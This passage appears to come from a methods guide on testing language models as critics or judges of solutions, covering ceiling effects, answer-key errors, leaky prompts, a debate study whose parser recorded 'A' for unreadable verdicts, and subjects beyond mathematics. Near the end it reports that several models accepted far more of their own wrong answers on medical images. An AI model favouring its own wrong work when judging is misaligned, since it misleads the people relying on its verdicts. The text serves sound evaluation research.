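| Results that hold only in mathematics | An effect shrinks or reverses in a second subject |

Ceiling effects hide real differences, as they may have done in the restaurant study, where critics caught nearly every error. The remedy is to use errors that are harder to catch rather than collect more judgments.

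Errors in the answer key distort the results of good critics most. Suppose 5% of the solutions labelled wrong are actually right, and a critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of truly wrong ones. Its measured false-acceptance rate is 14%, and almost a third of the acceptances counted as false are correct. Jin and colleagues had an expert recheck 100 of their automatic labels, and the expert agreed with 98. If a language model marks the solutions, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula that corrects an accuracy score for the marker's error rates, using a sample that people have also marked.

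Leaks are likely when a model rewrites the solutions, because it may hedge around a step it recognises as wrong. Prompts can also leak by implying that there is a mistake ("Find the mistake in this solution") or that there isn't ("Confirm that this solution is correct").

The software that reads the verdicts can also create an apparent effect. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Keeping every raw response lets experimenters count the unreadable verdicts afterward.

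Mathematics is convenient because the answers are easy to mark, but critics may behave differently on other subjects, even on tasks that look similar. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more of their own wrong answers on medical images than on general ones. Adding a second subject where checking works differently, such as factual questions, would test whether the effects also occur outside mathematics. Detecting a 10-point effect of tone there would require the same 155 problems, if verdicts are as steady as in mathematics.
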